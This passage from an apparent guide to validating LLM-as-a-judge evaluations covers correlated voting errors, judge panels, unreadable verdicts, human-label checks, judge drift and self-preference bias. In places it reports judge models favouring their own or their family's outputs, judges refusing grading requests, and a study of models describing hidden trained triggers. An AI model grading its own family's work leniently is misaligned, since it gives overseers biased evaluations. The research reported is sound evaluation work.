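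Converting scores from one scale to another isn't safe. When the researchers rescaled each model's three sets of scores to a common range, the sets agreed well on moral questions (0.958 on average) but much less well on MT-Bench (0.740). A judge that gives an essay 8 out of 10 might not have given it 4 out of 5, so a team that changes its scale should grade all the responses again.

### Asking for more votes

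Evaluators sometimes run a judge several times on each response and take the majority verdict. A judge that scores an item wrongly on one run tends to do so on the others, so voting improves a good judge less than it would if the votes were independent.

Yang and colleagues describe this with a correlation-corrected model. Each item has its own probability q that the judge will grade it correctly, and q varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average of q is p, the accuracy of a single vote. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if votes on an item are independent and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The two parameters of the distribution are

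α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

For an odd number of votes K, the probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(K, k) × B(k + α, K − k + β) / B(α, β)

The sum runs over every k greater than K/2, C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are correct, and B is the beta function. When ρ is high, most items have a q close to 0 or 1, so extra votes nearly always repeat the first. For an imaginary judge that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these accuracies:

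| Votes | Independent (ρ = 0) | Correlated (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges on LLMBar and 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, so using five votes instead of one gained about eight correct verdicts out of 419. If the votes had been independent, majority accuracy would have fallen to about 0.445 with three votes and 0.431 with five, because a single vote was right less than half the time. The corrected formula predicts almost no change from 0.463. Across all the repeated-vote tests on LLMBar, its median error was 0.008, compared with 0.078 for the formula that assumes independence.

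A panel of different models should make more varied mistakes, but the improvement can be small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators and estimated the number of effectively independent votes:

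effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. A panel of any size with this correlation would have fewer than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in one set, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel can still be useful when a team hasn't compared the judges with human labels to learn which is best. On the first set, the average judge was right on about 67.5% of the items, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. But agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it looks, because when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of those items.

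The record for repeated votes or a panel should include every individual verdict, the correlation between errors and the rule for combining votes. Different rules can produce different results from the same votes. In some of their tests, Kumar and colleagues counted an error if any of three votes reported it. This rule leads to more real errors being found than a majority rule does, but also to more false alarms.

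### When the verdict can't be read

Judges sometimes refuse to grade a response or ignore the output format. Han and Kim's judges returned at most four unreadable verdicts in 10,000, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39. Han and Kim recorded those comparisons as missing for the judge involved.

A debate experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a fallback rule that supplies a verdict can do much more damage. Two judges gave verdicts on a pair of responses, A and B, and then argued for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Other pairings of weak and strong judges gained 24.3 to 30.5 points.

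When the software couldn't read a judge's verdict, it recorded "A" in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. The experiment stored neither the judges' raw outputs nor whether each verdict had been readable, so nobody can tell how many of the first-round "A" verdicts came from the judges.

This could produce a gain without any persuasion. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the items, but its first-round verdict is unreadable on 30% of them. If "A" is the right answer half the time, its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. If all its verdicts are readable in the next round, its measured accuracy rises to 80% even though its judgments haven't changed. Yang and colleagues therefore present the result as a warning about record-keeping and don't attribute the gains to debate.

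The debates may not have been worth running even if the gains were real. Qwen3-4B paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on the same benchmark.

Kohli also replaced unreadable verdicts, but chose the substitutes by a repeatable random rule, so no label had an advantage. He disclosed the rule and the number of failures (28, less than 0.1% of all verdicts). So few substitutes could hardly affect his results, but recording "no verdict" would still be cleaner.

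For the invented evaluation, a suitable rule would be to resend the same request up to twice if the verdict is missing or unreadable, and to record "no verdict" with the reason if the retries also fail. The team should store every attempt. It must never resend a request to replace a readable verdict that looks wrong.

### Replacing the judge

A team may replace its judge model because the provider is retiring it or a better one has appeared. The tested model's score can then change even though its responses haven't.

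A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised the judge's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. But on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the 32B model scored 76.9% and the 1.7B model 77.9%. Across four successive MiniMax releases, no step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise sets, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

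Changing the judge can also change the ranking of the tested models. Han and Kim's five judges ranked the same nine chatbots using the same 4,000 pairs of responses. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, the two judges closest to the human ranking reversed two, while Luna reversed 15. More verdicts didn't solve this. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, Luna failed to settle on the voters' choice for 16 of the 23 pairs on which human voters had a clear preference.

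Before switching judge models, the team should run the old and new judges on the same stored responses. If the old model is no longer available, the team should compare the new judge's verdicts with the old judge's stored ones. The comparison should include only responses for which both judges gave a readable verdict, and the team should report how many it left out. If it adopts the new judge, the team must regrade every tested model's responses and give the evaluation a new version number.

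Suppose the team in the invented evaluation tried a new judge that changed 24 verdicts from incorrect to correct and 12 from correct to incorrect. The score would rise by 12, from 429 to 441 out of 600 (71.5% to 73.5%). But the two judges would disagree on 36 responses, and the team should read all of them before choosing a judge.

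## Checking the judge against human labels

A judge with fully recorded settings can still give wrong verdicts. To find out how often it does, the team has people grade some of the same responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the two sets.

### Drawing the labelled sample

The simplest method is to sample at random from the responses the judge is scoring. Results from somebody else's benchmark are a poor substitute. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by their kappa with each benchmark's labels, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

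In the invented evaluation, the labelled sample has 200 responses, separate from the 600 that are scored. That works as long as both sets come from the same model, with the same settings, on questions from the same pool.

If the evaluation covers several models, the sample must include responses from all of them, because the judge may be more lenient with some than with others. The team can guarantee this with a *stratified* sample, dividing the responses into groups and drawing a set number from each. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models react when users disagree with them, drew 320 responses this way, covering every model, task and subject area.

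The way items are selected for human labeling can greatly change the measured agreement. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias, chose half of its response pairs at random and the other half because they had produced disagreement. Claude's agreement with two human annotators, measured with a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, was 0.69 on the random half and 0.24 on the other. Only the random half can be used to estimate how well the judge does on the whole evaluation, though the other half is useful for finding where it goes wrong.

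Graders should see the same information as the judge, but not its verdict. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) did this for 400 claims that models had made about users. The annotator saw the same facts and context as the judge, and the software hid the judge's label, its reasoning and the name of the tested model. In contrast, *RobustMAD* (2026) showed five experts GPT-5's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and asked whether they agreed. The paper acknowledges that blind scoring would reduce the judge's influence on the experts, but considers it too laborious. It's easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to find the error in it, so agreement measured this way is probably too high.

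The team should write and test the judge's prompt using other responses, just as it tests its scoring rules on items from outside the evaluation.

### Two error rates

After the team has settled the 20 responses on which its graders disagreed, 140 responses in the invented sample are correct and 60 are incorrect. The judge's verdicts compare with the human labels like this:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
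|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 133 | 12 | 145 |
| Judge: incorrect | 7 | 48 | 55 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct responses that the judge marks correct, here 133/140, or 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of truly incorrect responses that it marks incorrect, here 48/60, or 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both this way, from responses that both people and the judge graded. Responses for which the judge gives no verdict need their own row.

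The judge agrees with the human labels on 181 of the 200 responses, or 90.5%, and kappa is 0.77. However, the judge passes one in five of the wrong answers, which neither figure shows. Agreement is high mainly because 70% of the responses are correct and the judge is good at recognising correct ones. If only 30% were correct, the same error rates would produce 84.5% agreement.

The judges in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) were much more lenient. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

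Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which made these judges look accurate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts on 90.7% of such data, slightly more than the invented judge does on its own sample. A program that approved everything would agree on 92.5%. The problem is visible in kappa, which would be only about 0.24 for the low-specificity judge and 0 for the program.

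Judges can also be too strict. People rated 92.8% of the feedback from one model, Qwen Coder Plus, as valid, while the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the largest error was an underestimate. The study covers a single task and judges from 2025 or earlier, so its error rates are a reason for caution about a current judge, but not an estimate of that judge's error rates.

Norman and colleagues recommend treating kappa, not percent agreement, as the main measure of a judge's reliability. They report that about 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain the whole difference, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if verdicts were spread evenly over "A", "B" and "tie". Their percentage excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa probably includes them, which is another reason to publish the full table.

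Counts matter because a sample may contain few errors. A random sample of 200 pieces of feedback from the Singapore data would contain about 15 invalid ones, so a single verdict would change specificity by almost seven points. To see more failures, a team might label 100 responses that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. In the invented case, the first group would contain about 92 correct and 8 incorrect responses, and the second about 13 correct and 87 incorrect. Specificity calculated directly from these labels would be 87 out of 95, or 92%, although the judge's real specificity is 80%. The team has to weight the two groups by their shares of all responses, 72.5% and 27.5%, before it calculates sensitivity or specificity.

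The team can also plant errors, for example by changing the final $18.00 to $16.00 in a correct response to the baker's question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to scientific claims and used human annotators to establish which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. They compared seven judges at settings where each was stable under harmless rewording. On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so results on planted errors belong in a separate table.

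The effect of the judge's errors also depends on what share of the verdicts it gives. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person regraded 521 of the judge's labels on details in bibliographies and agreed with about 80% of them. Substituting the person's labels changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, because exact matching had already settled 94.1% of the details.

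### Agreement among judge models

Some teams compare their judge with other judge models instead of with people. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four judges grade the same 300 conversations. It chose Qwen3.5-397B because its average agreement with the others was within half a point of the highest and it was the cheapest to run. The comparison shows that using another of the four would have given similar verdicts, but all four could be making the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes did.

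Judges learn from overlapping collections of text and go through similar training, so they may share blind spots. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Five judges scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, and three people had scored each answer independently. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of scorers:

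| What they scored | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Whether the answer makes things up | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Whether it meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level found among people, compared with 88% on the checkable rubric. Agreement among judges was therefore a weaker guide to their agreement with people on the subjective rubrics than on the checkable one.

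Larger panels did better, but only up to a point. On acceptable language, averaging all five judges raised the correlation with the human scores from about 0.25 to 0.38, while a single person reached about 0.43. These figures are higher than those in the table because the researchers compared judges and people with the average of two other raters. They estimate that no number of similar judges would reach the human level on either subjective rubric, though the remaining gap would be small. On the checkable rubric, two judges were enough to reach it.

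A majority vote of the 14 lenient judges in Jain and colleagues' Singapore study caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so voting did not correct their leniency. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the right threshold.

### A validation for each type of prompt

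SciIntBench tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. Some prompts make the misconduct obvious ("overt"), others disguise it ("covert"), and benign prompts ask for legitimate help. Sixteen models wrote 21,600 responses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each one refused or complied.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) checked its judge, GPT-5.5, against human labels on a sample of 1,000 responses, with 200 for each type of prompt, balanced across models, scientific fields and kinds of misconduct. Three people independently graded every response using the judge's rubric. Three of the responses were failed generations. On the other 997, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of the graders 90.8% of the time (kappa 0.857). Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.852 to 0.894.

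The results for each type of prompt are more informative:

| Prompt | All three people agree | GPT-5.5 agrees with the human majority | GPT-5.5 agrees with Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% | 96.3% |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% | 96.9% |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% | 92.4% |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last column covers all responses for which both judges gave a readable verdict, not just the labelled sample. On covert prompts, the two judges agreed on 92.4% of responses, but each disagreed with the human majority on more than a fifth of the labelled responses. A team that compared the judges only with each other would have missed this weakness.

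In the benchmark's results, models refused 45.4% of covert requests and 55.5% of overt ones, according to the judge. If most of the judge's errors on covert prompts go in one direction, they could create or hide a difference of ten points. The paper gives agreement and kappa for each type of prompt, but sensitivity and specificity would also have shown the direction of the errors. People also found the covert prompts hard to grade, so a clearer rubric might help both them and the judge.

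### Validating the final label

Some evaluations combine several judge decisions into one label. If two decisions are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. A team that checks each decision separately may overestimate the accuracy of the combined label.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compared two methods, SAR and IA, for getting a model to describe a hidden behaviour it learned in training, such as switching to French when a code word appears. One judge decided whether a response described the true behaviour. If it did not, further judge calls determined whether the model had made up a different behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński then validated the final labels.

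Kutsyk and Zieliński had six raters check samples of 173, 97 and 69 labels for three judging tasks. Four raters were people (the first author and three unpaid volunteers) and two were AI models. None saw the judge's verdict or which method had produced a response. Kutsyk and Zieliński stratified the samples by verdict and other features so that rare labels would appear, then weighted the results to correct the published rates.

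On whether a response described the true behaviour, kappa between the judge and the majority of the human raters was only 0.53. Of the responses that the judge accepted, the human majority confirmed 64%. The authors then worked out which of their claims survived:

| Claim | With the judge's labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a made-up behaviour, IA and SAR | 59% and 29% | 59% and 35% |
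| Which method describes the true behaviour more often, in seven tests | IA leads in three, SAR in four | The leader changes in one test |
| SAR's descriptions of a general tendency to give false answers | 420 of 500 | Roughly 110–150 of 500 |

The corrected figures in the first row pool the votes of all six raters. The paper still says that SAR "roughly halves" the rate of made-up behaviours, but a fall from 59% to 35% is a reduction of about 40%, and the reduction is only about 20% when using the volunteers' labels alone. The comparison in the last row still holds, although the original number does not, because IA produced no such descriptions.

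The validation is good, although the judge is mediocre. It has two weaknesses. The first author served as a rater, and the judge agreed with him better (kappa 0.61) than with the volunteers' majority (0.31), although the volunteers labelled fewer responses. The validation also used AI raters, which may share the judge's mistakes, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns. Kutsyk and Zieliński reported the AI raters' results separately from the human raters', so readers can leave them out.

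### When the judge seems better than the graders

A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a kappa of 0.52 between the judge and an expert on one distinction. Two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, which suggests that much of the judge's disagreement with the expert probably arose because the distinction was difficult to make.

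Judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found this when it compared the judge with the average of three human scores but compared the people with one another individually. The paper suggests that the judge's agreement was higher because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores. This effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. On the checkable rubric in the Indian-language study, the judges' correlation with individual people was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two people, but their correlation with the average of three people was 0.519.

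A fairer test leaves out one grader at a time and compares both that grader and the judge with the other graders. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ratings of code summaries, code readability and the notes that programmers write about their changes. The best judges from the original studies all fell below the human level overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

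Choosing items because certain graders disagree on them guarantees that those graders will look unreliable, but it doesn't put an outside judge at the same disadvantage. On code summaries that people had disagreed about, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to outperform the human graders, but when the researchers put one of those graders in the judge's place, that person also seemed to outperform the others. These results weigh against the view in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of human agreement on subjective questions.

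However, a judge can be better than non-experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports an automatic scorer that tracked experts more closely than crowdworkers did. It also cites a 2021 study of summaries in which the average scores of experts and crowdworkers had a correlation close to zero. The crowdworkers agreed with each other moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49), so labels can be fairly consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

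If non-experts are right about 90% of the responses, a perfect judge will agree with them only 90% of the time, and the table will show the other 10% as its errors. Hiring more non-experts won't fix this if they tend to make the same mistakes. The team should have experts grade the sample instead. If it can't afford that, experts can grade the responses where the judge and the non-experts disagree, plus some where they agree, without knowing which are which. When even experts know less than the judge, the team should use items whose answers it can check another way, such as by running a program or verifying a proof.

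### When the check expires

Sensitivity and specificity describe one judge, using one rubric, on one kind of response. A change to any of these means new work, but not always new labels:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge model, its prompt or its settings | Run the new judge on the existing labelled sample |
| The rubric | Have people regrade the sample, then run the judge again |
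| The kind of model being tested | Label a sample of the new model's responses |
| Nothing that the team knows of | Regrade a fixed set of responses at regular intervals |

The third row is the easiest to neglect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a team can reuse a judge's error rates for another tested model only if those rates stay the same for that model. A stronger model may make fewer but more convincing mistakes, which would make the judge's specificity lower than it was on the old sample.

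The last row is for detecting *judge drift*, a change in the judge's behaviour over time, which can happen without notice when a provider updates its service. A fall in the published scores doesn't show whether the judge became stricter or the tested model got worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes these cases with *anchor responses* (unrelated to the anchors in a rubric), a fixed set of responses with human labels. The software mixes them in with the responses to be scored, and the current judge grades them again. Since their text and labels stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

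The 200 labelled responses in the invented evaluation could serve as anchors. The judge passed 12 of the 60 incorrect ones on its first run. The team should rerun the judge on the anchors several times at the start, because some verdicts may change between runs. Suppose it passes between 11 and 14 incorrect responses in these reruns. If it passes 21 a month later, its specificity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.65, and the team should stop publishing new scores until it knows why.

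When a new judge gives numerical scores, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses anchors to choose among three remedies, depending on how the judge has changed. If the new judge is stricter or more lenient throughout, the team can adjust its scores. If it ranks the responses differently, no adjustment will restore the old scores, and the team has to re-score everything. If it can no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones, the team should withhold the new judge's scores.

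## When the judge and the tested model share a provider

A judge model can agree well with human labels overall and still grade one company's models more leniently than another's. The risk is most obvious when a company uses one of its own models to grade a new one. That arrangement can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

### What can go wrong

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards outputs of other models from the judge's family or provider. A company can avoid self-preference by using an older model to judge its new one, but family preference may remain.

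A *shared blind spot* is an error that the judge and the tested model have both learned. If the tested model falsely claims that two drugs are safe together, the judge may pass the answer because it has learned the same error, and it would do so whichever model wrote it. Switching to another company's judge may not help much. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared how their judges scored answers about health, the three pairs of judges with the most similar scoring each combined models from different providers.

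The provider's interest in a high score is a separate problem from bias in the judge model, because it affects the choices people make. A company could try three judges and publish only the highest score, which would be misleading even if none of the judges favoured any provider's models. An independent laboratory with no stake in the result may still pick a judge that favours models from the judge's own provider.

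*Preference leakage* can occur when the judge helped to make the tested model's training data. The two models need not share a provider, since a small company might train its model on answers written by a large company's model and then use that same model as the judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write and grade image captions, reports a similar case. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT had reused some of LLaVA-1.5's training data, and LLaVA-OneVision had learned partly from image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model. All three belong to one family, so the high scores could come from leakage, family preference or both.

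In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported "self-enhancement", a judge model's tendency to favour its own text, among the biases of judge models. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that judges better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Recent work has concentrated on distinguishing this bias from cases where the judge correctly rates its own text higher.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

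If a judge gives its own provider's model 80% and a rival's model 70%, the scores alone don't show whether the judge is biased or the provider's model is better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed how badly this comparison can mislead. The study used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) as both candidates and judges. Four judges, one from each family, compared all six pairs of candidates on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own responses, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

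A candidate's *support* from a judge is the share of comparisons it wins, counting half a win when the verdict changes with the order of the responses. The gap between a judge's support for its own family's candidate and its average support for the other three mostly measured which candidate was better. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidate's quality, as estimated from the whole panel's verdicts. Qwen was the strongest candidate, and the Qwen judge gave it 0.620 and the others 0.460 on average, a gap of 0.160. Yi was the weakest, and the Yi judge gave it 0.497 and the others 0.501. Taken alone, these gaps would suggest that the Qwen judge was strongly biased and the Yi judge was fair.

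The solution is to keep the candidate fixed and change the judge:

lift = support from the candidate's own-family judge − average support from the other judges

For Qwen this is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's strength raises both terms equally, so it cancels. The results for all four families, in percentages, were:

| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift in points |
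|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

(Llama's lift is 3.4 rather than 3.3 because of rounding.) The Yi judge, which had looked fair, favoured its own family as much as the Qwen judge did. The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

The 7.6-point lift is relative to the other judges, and it is larger because they also favoured their own families, partly at Qwen's expense. The Qwen judge scored Qwen 5.7 points above the average of all four judges (56.3). However, 55.4% of the verdicts changed with the order of the responses, and these count as ties, which hides any preference in them.

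A judge might also be better than outsiders at recognising when its family's answers are good. To check this, the researchers had people compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models wrote them. The two graders whose work passed the quality checks agreed on 266 pairs. On the pairs that could be matched with verdicts from every judge, sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of support by 45%, or 47% after adjusting for the human verdicts. The adjustment should have reduced the effect if better answers explained the preference. But the graders agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so their labels can't rule out smaller differences in quality.

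Judges may favour familiar text, which could be part of the explanation. When the judges assigned a probability to each token of the responses, tokens from their own family were on average about twice as probable as tokens from other families. Including this in the statistical analysis reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a cause, because they didn't vary how predictable the text was while keeping its quality constant. Models in one family may also have similar standards for a good answer, which could make a response both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be rated highly.

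### Doctors' questions

All four of those families date from 2024. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown in random order without the models' names. As in the crossed calculation above, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

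| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

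The differences are published, and the average places are calculated from them and the published win rates. Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Sol put its answers near the top of the list, while the other judges put them slightly below the middle. Opus's difference was much smaller, but it could hardly have been larger because the other judges already placed its answers second on average.

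Simpler measures would have missed much of this. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, so its win rate alone does not suggest that it favours itself. On a scale from 0 to 5, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge gives everyone low scores, so comparing raw scores between judges mixes strictness with preference.

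Neither using a rubric nor hiding the models' names stopped the judges from favouring their own work. The rubric had five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Without it, the average difference on 100 of the questions was 1.26 places. On another 200 questions, the difference was 1.24 places with the names hidden, which is standard practice in human grading, and 1.15 with the names shown.

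Judges also ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it isn't separate evidence of family preference.

Ansari and colleagues published before doctors had finished reviewing the answers, so the cause of the 1.22-place difference is unclear. A judge with the same medical knowledge as the writer will tend to agree with an answer whether it is right or wrong. Some of the difference could therefore come from errors that a model makes as writer and misses as judge, and some from cases where the judge was right and the other seven judges were wrong. The effect also depends on the task. When the same models graded 200 simulated patient consultations, the average difference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

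### Studies that found little or no favour

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to 500 prompts that involve a risk to children, such as a request for messages that would win a child's trust. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also served as judges. The researchers first checked whether each judge failed its own family's responses less often than other families' responses, and saw no strong pattern. This comparison couldn't show whether the judges favoured their own families, because failure rates also depend on the quality of the responses.

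Their second analysis, which adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, found that the odds of a judge failing a response were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own model family. For example, if outside judges would fail 30% of a model's responses, a judge from the model's own family would fail about 23%. This modest leniency left the order of the models largely unchanged because their failure rates were far apart, ranging from 2.3% to 58.0%.

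Mukherjee and colleagues found no family preference in a second dataset of 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, where three models had answered every question. They took the extra credit that judges gave to their own family's answer and subtracted the extra credit that the same answer received from people and outside judges. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. But the judges also hardly tracked quality. Before any further training, their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.09 with human scores, and most used less than half the range that people used, which left little room to favour their own family's answers.

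*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own choices when none of the text is their own writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten then graded the 300 selections without being told which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections, and the average gap across all ten was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was still 0.18 after adjusting for each judge's strictness and for the fact that some models' selections scored well with most judges. It fell to 0.003 only when the researchers also excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

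Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can produce a convenient result. Here, an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the preference vary between them also found no significant average preference. But it found large differences between judges, so some may favour themselves while others do the opposite, even if the average is near zero.

The same researchers then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. This seems to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly weakened the preference. One possible reason is that "your own" is unambiguous, while a model may not recognise a product name as its own. A judge's prompt shouldn't reveal who wrote the response being graded, although hiding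 this is not enough on its own.

Even the direction of the bias can vary between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models each choose between their own answer and another that two outside judges had scored almost equally. The baseline was how often a model picked a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 30.7 percentage points more often than this baseline, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 22.9 points less often. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured the other answers.

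The method depends on the preferences of the two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against its own answers whenever it correctly preferred the alternative. The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's preference for a style that its own answers happen to share, such as long explanations.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the judges read and how they gave their verdicts:

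| Study | What the judges graded | Form of the verdict | Favour for own model or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Answers to doctors' questions | Ranking of eight answers | Large for some judges, present in all |
| Awuni and colleagues | Open-ended chatbot responses | Choice between two | 3.4 to 8.4 points |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Responses to risky prompts | Score of 1 to 5 for breaking a safety policy | Modest |
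| Mukherjee and colleagues | Health answers in Indian languages | Separate scores on four rubrics | None detected |
| Chae and colleagues | Selections from fixed sentences | Scores of 1 to 7 | No clear favour on average |

Judges' preferences probably depend on how much of the text a model wrote itself. When judges saw only sentences that the models had selected but not written, they showed no clear preference on average, which fits the finding about familiar text. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source 51% of the time, when chance was 10%. The judges may not have detected that pattern, or it may not have affected their judgments.

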